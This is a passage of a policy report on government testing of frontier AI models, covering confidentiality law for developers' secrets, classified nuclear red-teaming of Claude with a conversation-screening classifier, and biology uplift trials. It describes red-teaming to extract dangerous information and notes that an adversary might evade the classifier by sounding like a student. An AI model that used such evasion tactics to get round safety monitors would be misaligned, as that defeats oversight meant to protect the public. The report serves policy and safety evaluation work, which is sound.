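These evaluators all work for private organisations, and their reports don't replace a government test. The reports could still help officials decide what to test, particularly if the evaluators could also brief a cleared government team on findings they can't publish. The government could also place its own staff inside companies, as it does with bank examiners, but it would need a lot of people. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to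 assess AI risks*, thinks six researchers are too few to audit one frontier developer. Placing six at each of the five companies with CAISI agreements would take 30 people, twice the number of specially hired experts that H.R. 9363 would allow.

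## Legal protection for developers' secrets

Once a developer's weights or training methods leak, nobody can make them secret again. A developer that gives government testers deep access therefore relies on the law to deter leaks, keep its secrets out of public records and limit what officials do with them. No single US statute does all of this. The main instruments are:

| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Penalty |
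|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act | Business secrets that officials learn at work | Federal employees and a few other named groups | No stated limit | Up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal |
| Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information from outside the federal government | Agencies that answer records requests | As long as the information stays confidential | None |
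| CRADA | The partner's secrets and some results of the joint work | The laboratory, its agency and the partner | No stated limit for the partner's secrets; up to 5 years for results, or 30 in special cases | None in the CRADA statute |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Whatever the parties list | Those who sign | As agreed | Damages or a court order |
| Protected critical infrastructure information | Security information about vital systems that companies volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security | Federal employees, and others who receive it under the department's rules | Until it loses its protected status | For federal employees, up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal |
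| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls whose release could damage national security | Anyone the government entrusts with it | Usually 10 to 25 years | Up to 10 years in prison for most leaks |

### Criminal law and public records

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) forbids federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or finances. That is broad enough to cover model weights and training methods, but the maximum sentence is one year in prison, compared with ten for an official who leaks a crop report early (U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC, a service that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two for fiscal year 2026 in a count made before the year ended (*Disclosure of confidential information generally*).

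The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request an agency's records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from outside the federal government. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, courts have defined trade secrets narrowly for this purpose, as information that relates directly to how a product is made. An appeals court ruled that an airbag's features and performance didn't qualify. By that reasoning, a developer's training method could be a trade secret, but Exemption 4 would protect its model's test scores only if they qualified as confidential commercial information.

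The Supreme Court made that easier in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked for data on how much food-stamp money individual shops took in. According to Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, courts had long required proof that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information. The Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

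The Supreme Court left open whether an assurance of confidentiality is essential. Since then, judges have looked for practical signs of secrecy, such as restrictive markings, limits on access and confidentiality agreements. They have also ruled against secrecy when an agency warned that it might publish the information. A California court treated references to FOIA and the Privacy Act on a loan application as such a warning. A testing agreement should therefore explicitly promise confidentiality, and its drafters should watch for standard wording that weakens that promise.

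Exemption 4 allows an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The prohibition on release comes from the Trade Secrets Act, as FOIA Update's *Discretionary Disclosure and Exemption 4* (1985) explained to agencies. A company that learns of a planned release can file a reverse FOIA suit to stop it. The federal appeals court in Washington had held that the act covered at least everything in Exemption 4, but the Supreme Court widened the exemption in 2019, so it may now cover some information that an official could release without committing a crime.

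### When disclosure is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get its pesticides registered. Congress later let the agency disclose some of that data and use it to judge rivals' applications. The Court looked at what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch:

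- Before October 1972, the pesticide law contained no promise of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking. The Court refused to treat the Trade Secrets Act as such a promise.
- Between 1972 and 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After the 1978 amendments, Monsanto knew the new rules and accepted them in return for registration. Disclosure under those rules was not a taking.

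Monsanto could not stop the disclosure and could only sue for compensation afterwards. A developer with a written guarantee would similarly have a claim if officials decided to publish its secrets, and the compensation for a frontier model's weights could be enormous. The developer would have a much weaker claim if a hacker or a dishonest employee stole the weights, because a taking generally requires a decision by the government.

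The 1978 rule would matter most under a compulsory scheme such as the American AI Security Act. The government would argue that developers who submit a model know the terms and get permission to deploy it in return. But in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend that reasoning to raisin growers. It held that selling raisins, unlike selling hazardous products such as pesticides, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property. A model that can break into company networks looks more like a pesticide. However, developers can currently release such a model without a licence, which helps their case.

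### Research contracts and nondisclosure agreements

CAISI's contract with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Under the CRADA statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements*, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner. It may also keep results of the joint work confidential, and exempt them from FOIA, for up to five years after they are developed, if they would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied them. If a contractor runs the laboratory, the agency decides whether to protect the results.

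The second rule is especially useful for testing because it covers information that government staff produce themselves. Congress added a longer option in November 2021, according to Counsel Stack's *Cooperative research and development agreements*. An agency can now extend protection to 30 years if information of that kind could reasonably need that long to reach commercialisation. The clause gives nuclear technology as an example and fits a chatbot's test results much less well, so five years is the safer assumption for those results. The test questions might still be current after five years, even though a frontier model would be long out of date.

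The parties need to sign a CRADA before a model is ready. When a contractor runs the laboratory, as at Los Alamos, the laboratory's agency normally has 30 days to review a proposed agreement, which is as long as the whole testing window in Executive Order 14409. The parties should also agree on who owns any new testing methods, since the government normally receives a free licence to use inventions made under a CRADA.

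Nondisclosure agreements are more flexible. A developer can use one to ban testers from reusing what they learn, make them delete the weights on a certain date, or require each contractor to personally promise secrecy. The agreement binds only those who sign it, and an agency can't use it to avoid its obligations under FOIA. Federal law also preserves employees' right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, whatever they have signed.

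### Infrastructure information and classification

Congress created the category of protected critical infrastructure information in 2002 so that companies running systems such as power grids would tell the government about weaknesses in those systems. The category covers information that a company voluntarily submits to the Department of Homeland Security with a request for protection. This information is exempt from disclosure under federal and state public records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent.

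This protection would suit a developer whose model finds a flaw in a power station's software. It fits model weights badly, because they are not information about the security of infrastructure, and giving something to NIST is not the same as submitting it to Homeland Security. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that courts could later order companies to produce vulnerability data they share through the clearinghouse that President Trump set up in his June order. Submitting such data as protected infrastructure information, where it qualifies, might reduce that risk.

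Classification carries the heaviest penalties, and it binds contractors as well as officials. But under the general rules, which President Obama set in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and they can't do so to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment. They can classify a question about weapons and the model's answer to it, but not a company's weights merely to protect its business. Even if the weights are on a classified machine, the developer has the same weights on its ordinary servers. Weights that officials have retrained on secret data are different, because they may reveal some of that data.

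### A journalist requests the transcripts

In Forsham v. Harris (1980), the Supreme Court held that FOIA applies only to records that an agency has created or obtained. If CAISI's testers read the transcripts of an unclassified cyber test on the developer's machines and keep no copy, a journalist may therefore be unable to get them through a FOIA request.

If CAISI has the transcripts, Exemption 4 protects them only to the extent that CAISI obtained the information in them from outside the federal government. Test results may not meet this condition, as *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969) shows. The Veterans Administration had tested commercial hearing aids using methods from the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), and had given each manufacturer the raw scores for only its own models. A consumer group requested the results, and the federal court for the Southern District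 of New York ruled that Exemption 4 did not apply to the test data. The court found that although the hearing aids came from outside the government, government staff had produced the data with their own expertise and equipment.

According to Anderson, the appeals judge, the court still refused to release the comparative scores and scoring schemes, and Consumers Union appealed that part of the ruling. The appeals court dismissed the case as moot in 1971, so it never ruled on the refusal. The lower court had relied on a general discretion to withhold records even when no exemption covers them. Several appeals courts, including the one in Washington, later rejected that discretion, so an agency today should not count on a judge to do the same.

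Other rulings give developers more protection. In 2004 an appeals court treated inspectors' notes on a company's raisins, including their size and sugar content, as information obtained from the company. In 2021 a judge let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold its own comments because readers could have worked out an aircraft maker's information from them. A transcript contains both the developer's information and CAISI's own material. CAISI would have a strong case for withholding a model's hidden reasoning if that reasoning reveals how the developer trained the model. It would have a weaker case for withholding its own tasks, scores and staff notes, and FOIA requires agencies to release the parts they can reasonably separate from the secret ones.

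If the test took place under a CRADA, CAISI could avoid much of this argument by using the five-year protection for results.

### Contractors and evaluators who leave

Suppose an engineer at Los Alamos copies the weights of a closed model from the Venado supercomputer and puts them on the internet. Private contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so the engineer is probably not a federal employee. Under the Trade Secrets Act, the first thing prosecutors must prove is that the defendant was a US officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors. The Act also names a few outsiders it covers, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but not laboratory contractors.

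Prosecutors would have to use another law, such as the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which applies to anyone. It carries up to 10 years in prison for stealing trade secrets, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. For the lesser offence, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. An engineer who released the weights on principle would dispute that, though prosecutors could answer that every company that downloads them benefits. They might also bring charges of computer crime or theft. The developer could sue the engineer, but no individual could pay for the loss of a frontier model, so the developer should make sure that its agreement binds the company that runs the laboratory.

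An evaluator who leaves CAISI for a rival developer could remember a useful training trick without copying anything. The Trade Secrets Act applies to someone "being" a federal employee, so it is doubtful that it covers disclosures made after the person leaves. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the developer that owns the secrets can sue the evaluator and the new employer if they use them. But a judge can't stop someone from taking a job merely because of what they know, and proving where an idea came from is very hard.

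The CRADA rules deal with part of this problem. Employees of contractor-run laboratories generally may not have a substantial role in negotiating or approving a CRADA with a company if they are discussing a job there. That covers the people who arrange the contract, but not the evaluators who later read the model's reasoning. An agency could ask evaluators to accept a waiting period before they join another developer, but this would make them harder to recruit, which is a serious drawback when so few people have the skills.

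### Congress, regulators and government buyers

A congressional committee is in a much stronger position than a journalist to get CAISI's results. FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Trade Secrets Act has no exception for Congress, although the next section of the criminal code, on bank examinations, does. In the 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless let the Federal Trade Commission give companies' trade secrets to congressional committees, presuming that the committees would handle the information responsibly. The Justice Department has treated requests from individual members of Congress more like requests from the public.

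Developers can't rely on criminal law once a congressional committee has their secrets, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. An agency can reduce the risk of disclosure by offering a briefing or letting members read the results in a secure room. Officials should not promise a developer that Congress will never see its secrets.

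Developers also worry about how officials use results inside the government. The Trade Secrets Act and Exemption 4 restrict disclosure but not use. In the Monsanto case, the Supreme Court said the act did not assure the company that the EPA wouldn't use its data internally. If CAISI finds that a model leaks customers' data, neither law clearly prevents a regulator that lawfully receives the finding from opening an investigation, or a department from cancelling its order for the model.

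A ban on using test results against a developer would make developers more willing to supply a model with its safeguards off. It would also force officials to ignore evidence of real faults, and few taxpayers would want an agency to buy software another agency knows is unsafe. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn that companies that stay outside the order's framework may find it harder to win government contracts. A sensible compromise would stop officials from penalising a developer for what a safeguards-off model does, while letting them act on faults in the version customers receive.

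### The complaint about secrecy

Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part in the Argus Leader case, argued that FOIA helps the public examine the relationship between government and business, and should not stop working whenever both want secrecy. A voluntary testing agreement fits that description quite well, since the developer wants to protect its product and the agency wants to keep its access. Ropes & Gray raises a related concern about Executive Order 14409, whose classified criteria will not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

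The law places some limits on secrecy. Since 2016, an agency that withholds a record must also show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. Courts in Washington and New York look for harm to the company's commercial interests, which brings back part of the test that the Supreme Court abolished. A California court disagreed, reasoning that losing confidentiality is harm enough. A Washington court also ruled that damage to a company's reputation does not by itself make information commercial. A developer therefore couldn't hide a finding that its model had attacked strangers' computers just because the finding was embarrassing.

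The public can learn a lot from evaluations without seeing trade secrets. For example, UK AISI published how often GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack, and that figure would not help a rival train a model. The good reasons for keeping test questions and working attacks secret mostly concern security. In 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, a policy choice that none of the confidentiality laws described here required.

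### What contracts can settle and what needs a statute

The order itself gives developers little they could enforce. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but Trump specified that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. Ropes & Gray noted in June that the details remained to be negotiated. A president can't create a new crime or FOIA exemption by order. To have a claim like the one Monsanto won for its 1972–78 data, a developer would need a guarantee in a statute or a signed agreement.

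The government already protects developers' secrets through criminal penalties for federal employees who disclose them, FOIA Exemption 4 for material that developers supply, the CRADA rules and classification. Agencies still need to adapt existing agreements into a standard contract for frontier testing, with an explicit promise of secrecy, limits on use, a date for deleting the weights and personal commitments from contractors. They can do this without waiting for Congress.

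There is no criminal penalty aimed at contractors and former staff. Congress could write one that covers any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States", as the law on crop reports does, and add people who have left. None of the 2026 proposals discussed earlier is known to do this. S. 3952 and section 401 of the House draft would create a FOIA exemption for their testing programme, as H.R. 9363 would for CAISI. An exemption limited to what developers submit would leave test results as exposed as the hearing-aid data. A U.S. Code (2010) provision for an Energy Department research programme on metal casting avoids this by protecting both the companies' secrets and, for up to five years, the results of the research.

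A statute is also the only reliable way to bind every agency to the same limits on using developers' secrets. The limit in H.R. 9363 covers only regulation, which arguably does not include deciding not to buy a model or bringing a criminal prosecution. The bill's sponsors should state whether its rule on developers' consent to publication applies to a request from Congress, and whether the protections continue for material CAISI already holds when the provisions expire.

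## Classified testing for nuclear weapons knowledge

In most tests the developer has the more valuable secrets. In tests on nuclear weapons the government does, and a separate law protects them. That makes nuclear weapons the clearest case for a testing facility that the government runs itself. The argument has three premises:

1. Only people who know the secret answers can tell a dangerous reply from a confident mistake.
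2. US law treats those answers as secret from the moment somebody works them out.
3. Only people with the right clearance, using approved systems, may handle them.

If all three hold, neither a developer nor a university can properly grade a model on the questions that matter most, however good its scientists are. Nobody can check an answer about a nuclear weapon by trying it out, but other fields are less closed. A cyber tester can run an attack to see whether it works, and plenty of biologists outside government can judge a laboratory procedure.

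### What the law makes secret

Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data in 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy regulation that implements the act, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to generate energy. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

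Most government secrets are unclassified until an official decides to classify them. But Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is "born secret", no matter who produces it or how. When new information fits the definition, officials treat it as Restricted Data until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides. The director considers how widely known the information is, whether it would help terrorists or hostile states, and whether the public would benefit from its release. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director can't classify it.

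The second premise is therefore true of only part of the subject. The department presumes that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are secret. It presumes that basic physics, civilian power reactors and general descriptions of how production works are not. CAISI could test a model on those open subjects with ordinary staff and computers, and save the classified tests for models that do well.

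An uncleared physicist could also catch many wrong answers, which weakens the first premise a little. But a better physicist is more likely to work out the secret independently. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work.

The Energy Department's Q clearance lets a person see Restricted Data up to the Top Secret level, but only if they have completed training and have a need to know. Only a trained reviewer with expertise in the subject may decide whether a document contains Restricted Data, and reviewers must repeat their training every two years. A testbed needs such a reviewer for its transcripts and weapons scientists to grade the answers, though one person could do both jobs.

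### A chatbot works it out from public sources

Suppose a commercial model trained only on public text combines information from that text into a correct answer on a subject that the department presumes secret, and does so for an ordinary customer on the company's standard servers.

The nearest precedent dates from 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine, to stop an article on the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written it from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented ideas that nobody had published "in conjunction with one another", and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. Officials dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on it.

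Zhang and Henderson conclude from the case that a model's instructions for building a bomb may well be Restricted Data, even if all the information they drew on was public. They suggest that the weights of an open model might be born secret if anyone could extract the information from them. With a closed model, whose developer can filter the outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

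Under the department's own, narrower regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information as Restricted Data when private people generate it without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then publish a notice, though it doesn't have to give details. These limits do not apply to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. The same reply from a model can therefore have a different status depending on whether a private user or a government tester asked the question.

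| Where the reply appears | Probable status under the regulation | Who may read and store it |
|---|---|---|
| A government test on a classified system | Restricted Data, unless a review finds otherwise | Cleared, trained staff with a need to know, on approved systems |
| A government test on an ordinary system | The same | The same people, so uncleared testers must stop and report it |
| A developer's test on the government's behalf | Probably the same | Probably the same people |
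| A customer's chat, or a developer's own test | Not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides so in writing | The developer's staff, but passing it on is legally risky |

A developer would be unwise to rely on the last row. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime for anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to communicate it with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. A court that followed the *Progressive* judge might infer such a reason to believe from the content alone. The prudent course is to lock the transcript away, let as few people as possible read it and call the Energy Department.

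If CAISI copies the same transcript onto an office computer, the government controls that copy, and the stricter rules may apply. Staff must protect anything that might be Restricted Data at the highest level it could need, even before a reviewer has looked at it. An agreement for unclassified testing should therefore state who stops the run, whom they call and what happens to the computer.

The developer also can't ask people with access to Restricted Data whether the answer was right. The Code of Federal Regulations bars them from confirming the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original text. Restricted Data also stays classified after a leak. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process that any developer can use, since private conversations with officials work only for a handful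 of large companies. Such a process for uncleared developers is arguably the main legal component that still has to be built.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA has done the best-documented testing of a commercial model for nuclear weapons knowledge. In April 2024, its specialists began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous information out of the model. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. These details come from Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

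The work took place in Amazon's Top Secret cloud. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED magazine article, reports that the Energy Department already had servers there. So the most expensive component was already in place. Anthropic told Axios it believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. It may have been first by only a small margin, since Microsoft disclosed a month after the tests began that it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for the intelligence agencies.

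Anthropic did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, so the public knows that NNSA could run such a test but not whether any of Claude's answers worried the testers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale since June 2024, so at least part of the pilot tested a model that customers were already using. A testbed for unreleased models would have to work much faster.

### Turning a secret judgement into a filter

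If NNSA finds a problem, it has to help the developer fix it without revealing the secret. Most of a company's engineers have no clearance, and a list of the model's correct answers would be a list of nuclear secrets. Anthropic and NNSA got around this by building a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they did it:

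1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year.
2. They drew up a list of signs that distinguish a conversation about weapons development from one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team.
3. Anthropic built a classifier from the list. It also used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some harmless and some concerning.
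4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked that the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the cycle.

The artificial prompts also let NNSA check the classifier without reading customers' conversations, which Anthropic did not want to show to a national security agency. Anthropic could build the classifier without learning why NNSA considered a particular sign important.

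Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives the classifier's overall accuracy as 96.2%.

These figures are good, but the test was small and most of its prompts were concerning. There were no false alarms, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong were the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning ones that it missed. About 73% of the set was therefore concerning. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300 prompts. A set of 300 would have included about 220 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no errors on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be almost 4%, at the usual 95% confidence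 level.

A low false-positive rate matters because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. If ten of 100,000 such conversations were concerning and the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones, staff would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms to find nine or ten real ones.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic applied it to a share of real traffic. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a reasonable check, but the red-teamers used deliberately concerning prompts, and a patient adversary would try to sound like a student.

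The classifier identifies what a conversation is about but doesn't check whether Claude's answers are correct, so each new model still needs cleared graders. It also works only where the developer controls access to the model. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without any filter, so its developer would have to use NNSA's findings earlier, when choosing training data or deciding whether to release the weights.

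### Other developers

Anthropic offered its method to the rest of the industry through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that the leading AI companies set up to work on safety. The forum's own programme on nuclear risks brings together experts from inside and outside its member companies. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* warns that publications on this subject can be hazardous, so the forum releases material only after specialists have reviewed it.

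The list of warning signs should transfer easily between companies because it describes users' conversations rather than one model's behaviour. Test results apply only to the model tested, so NNSA would have to red-team each company's model separately, which CAISI's agreements with developers allow. The laboratories have OpenAI's o3 on a classified network at Los Alamos, but they installed it for research. Weapons scientists who use a model every day may notice weapons knowledge in its answers, which is useful but doesn't replace a systematic test.

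Covering several developers would also make NNSA's nuclear tests less vulnerable to a dispute with any one of them. Anthropic's dispute with the administration in early 2026 led NNSA to pause work that used the company's models.

### Instructions from the White House

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan AI testbeds and evaluation tools, including tools for nuclear threats. A year later the White House followed with a national security memorandum that was much more specific. It told the department, acting mainly through NNSA, to seek to develop:

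- computers that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests with Restricted Data
- automated tests that staff would update regularly
- an interface through which people could red-team a model
- the technical and legal means to move models onto these computers quickly and securely, whether they belonged to the government, a company or the public.

Biden also gave NNSA 30 days to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model after receiving it at the right classification level. The voluntary window in Executive Order 14409 is also 30 days, but the memorandum's period started only once the model was available on a suitable system, so installation didn't use up testing time. NNSA had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning or other changes that might improve its performance. The department had to report its findings to the president at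 least once a year, with advice on whether anything needed correcting and whether the tests were good enough.

The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes NNSA as the lead for nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government. The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, was given most of the other subjects. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) notes that the institute's role explicitly excluded nuclear risks.

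NNSA's work with Claude demonstrates two of the four items on the list, the classified computers and the red-teaming by people. Anthropic doesn't mention automated tests in its account of that work, and these matter most for speed. A team that takes a year to learn a model's weaknesses by hand can't assess a new one in 30 days unless it has turned much of what it learned into tests a computer can run and, at least provisionally, grade. The computer and the answer key would both have to be classified.

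President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the memorandum's first deadline for NNSA fell a month later. Axios had asked in November 2024 whether the testing partnerships would survive the transition. NNSA's partnership with Anthropic did. The two announced their classifier seven months into the new administration, and Anthropic described the evaluations as continuing.

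The legal basis for this testing became weaker, however, because Executive Order 14409 does not assign NNSA any testing of models for nuclear knowledge. The agency can test models with a developer's consent, but a future head of NNSA who needed the staff for other work could quietly end the programme. A programme required by statute would be harder to end. H.R. 9363 would authorise classified nuclear evaluations at CAISI, which would still have to borrow NNSA's experts to grade the answers.

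### Whether knowledge is the real obstacle

Some critics think testing chatbots for nuclear weapons knowledge misses the main obstacle to getting a weapon, which is the material. The original science is 80 years old, but producing plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes large, expensive plants. North Korea built its weapons without a chatbot's help, as the WIRED article notes. Phillips similarly thought his student design showed the need for stronger safeguards on plutonium. Since a student could produce a design on paper in 1976, a model that can do so now seems to add little risk.

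Restricted Data includes information on producing bomb material, so a model that solved a production problem would help with the main obstacle. A government that already had the material would also still have a lot to learn, because a design on paper is a long way from a working weapon. The memorandum also covered radiological risks, where the objection about bomb material applies less.

The disagreement depends on whether anyone could get the nuclear material for a weapon but lacks the knowledge to build one. The objection is nearly decisive for a lone extremist, who is very unlikely to get the material. It is much weaker for a state that has reactors but few experienced weapons scientists, though a model would more likely save such a state time than give it something it could never have had otherwise.

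Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, raises a different doubt in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*. She calls Anthropic's promise about Claude "security theater" and argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to protect if Claude never saw nuclear secrets. But Morland and Phillips never had access to the secrets either, and the government still thought their work dangerous enough to suppress. Officials have to test a model to find out whether it can piece together as much as Morland and Phillips did.

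Khlaaf may still be right about today's models, and NNSA's unpublished results are the best evidence on the question. If NNSA tried to settle it by announcing every model that had revealed nothing of concern, a would-be bomb-maker could take its silence about any other model as a sign that the model was worth asking.

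## Biological laboratories and physical checks on AI biology tests

Biologists, unlike nuclear weapons scientists, can often try out a model's answer in the laboratory. This takes weeks or months, so evaluators run most biology tests on screen and check a small part of the results in laboratories. They want to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than without it. The comparison group can normally use the internet, because an attacker would have it anyway.

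### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | What the model knows, and whether it can diagnose a failed experiment from a description | Whether a user would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
| Expert-graded protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) | Whether a plan contains every essential step | Whether the plan works, and whether its reader could carry it out |
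| Model-assisted design | Whether a model can produce a usable DNA design or a script for a laboratory robot | Getting hold of materials and doing the bench work |
| Wet-lab validation (physical laboratory work) | Whether instructions work, or whether people succeed with the model's help | Dangerous organisms, and usually the newest models |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates score about 38%. The best models passed that score in early 2024. But you can tell little from a model's own score about how much it would help a beginner. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models working alone 55 to 61%. Part of the gap between the novices and the models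 working alone may be because the novices used older models.

Novices still benefit a lot from AI models on biology tasks done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices tasks that lasted up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field.

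UK AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, on which a score below five means that something essential is missing. Non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus compared with the internet group, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as almost five times "more likely", which overstates the difference because odds are successes divided by failures. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the group with models succeeded, or 2.7 times the success rate.

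Paper trials can also reach different conclusions because they measure different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), with 527 red teams and 67 expert judges, measured uplift against a fixed threshold and found biology the least worrying of its four subjects. A model can multiply a novice's chances and still leave them below such a threshold. The American developer Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, which people can already download, to find out what releasing Beam would add. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the trial was too small for statistical significance and covered only one pathogen.

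AI models have done better on parts of a design job than on complete designs. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents beat the median expert on three separate tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. Researchers then ran some of one model's scripts on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% on *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests complete designs. Its errors usually came from poor experimental reasoning, such as a missing control, and seldom from a lack of basic knowledge. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that current models are convincing enough to mislead the people most likely to rely on them.

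### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest physical test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

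Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

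The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also did so about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

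Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success, modestly increase it or double it, but it probably doesn't make success more than 2.6 times as likely.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, those with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

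### Why the trial could miss a modest effect

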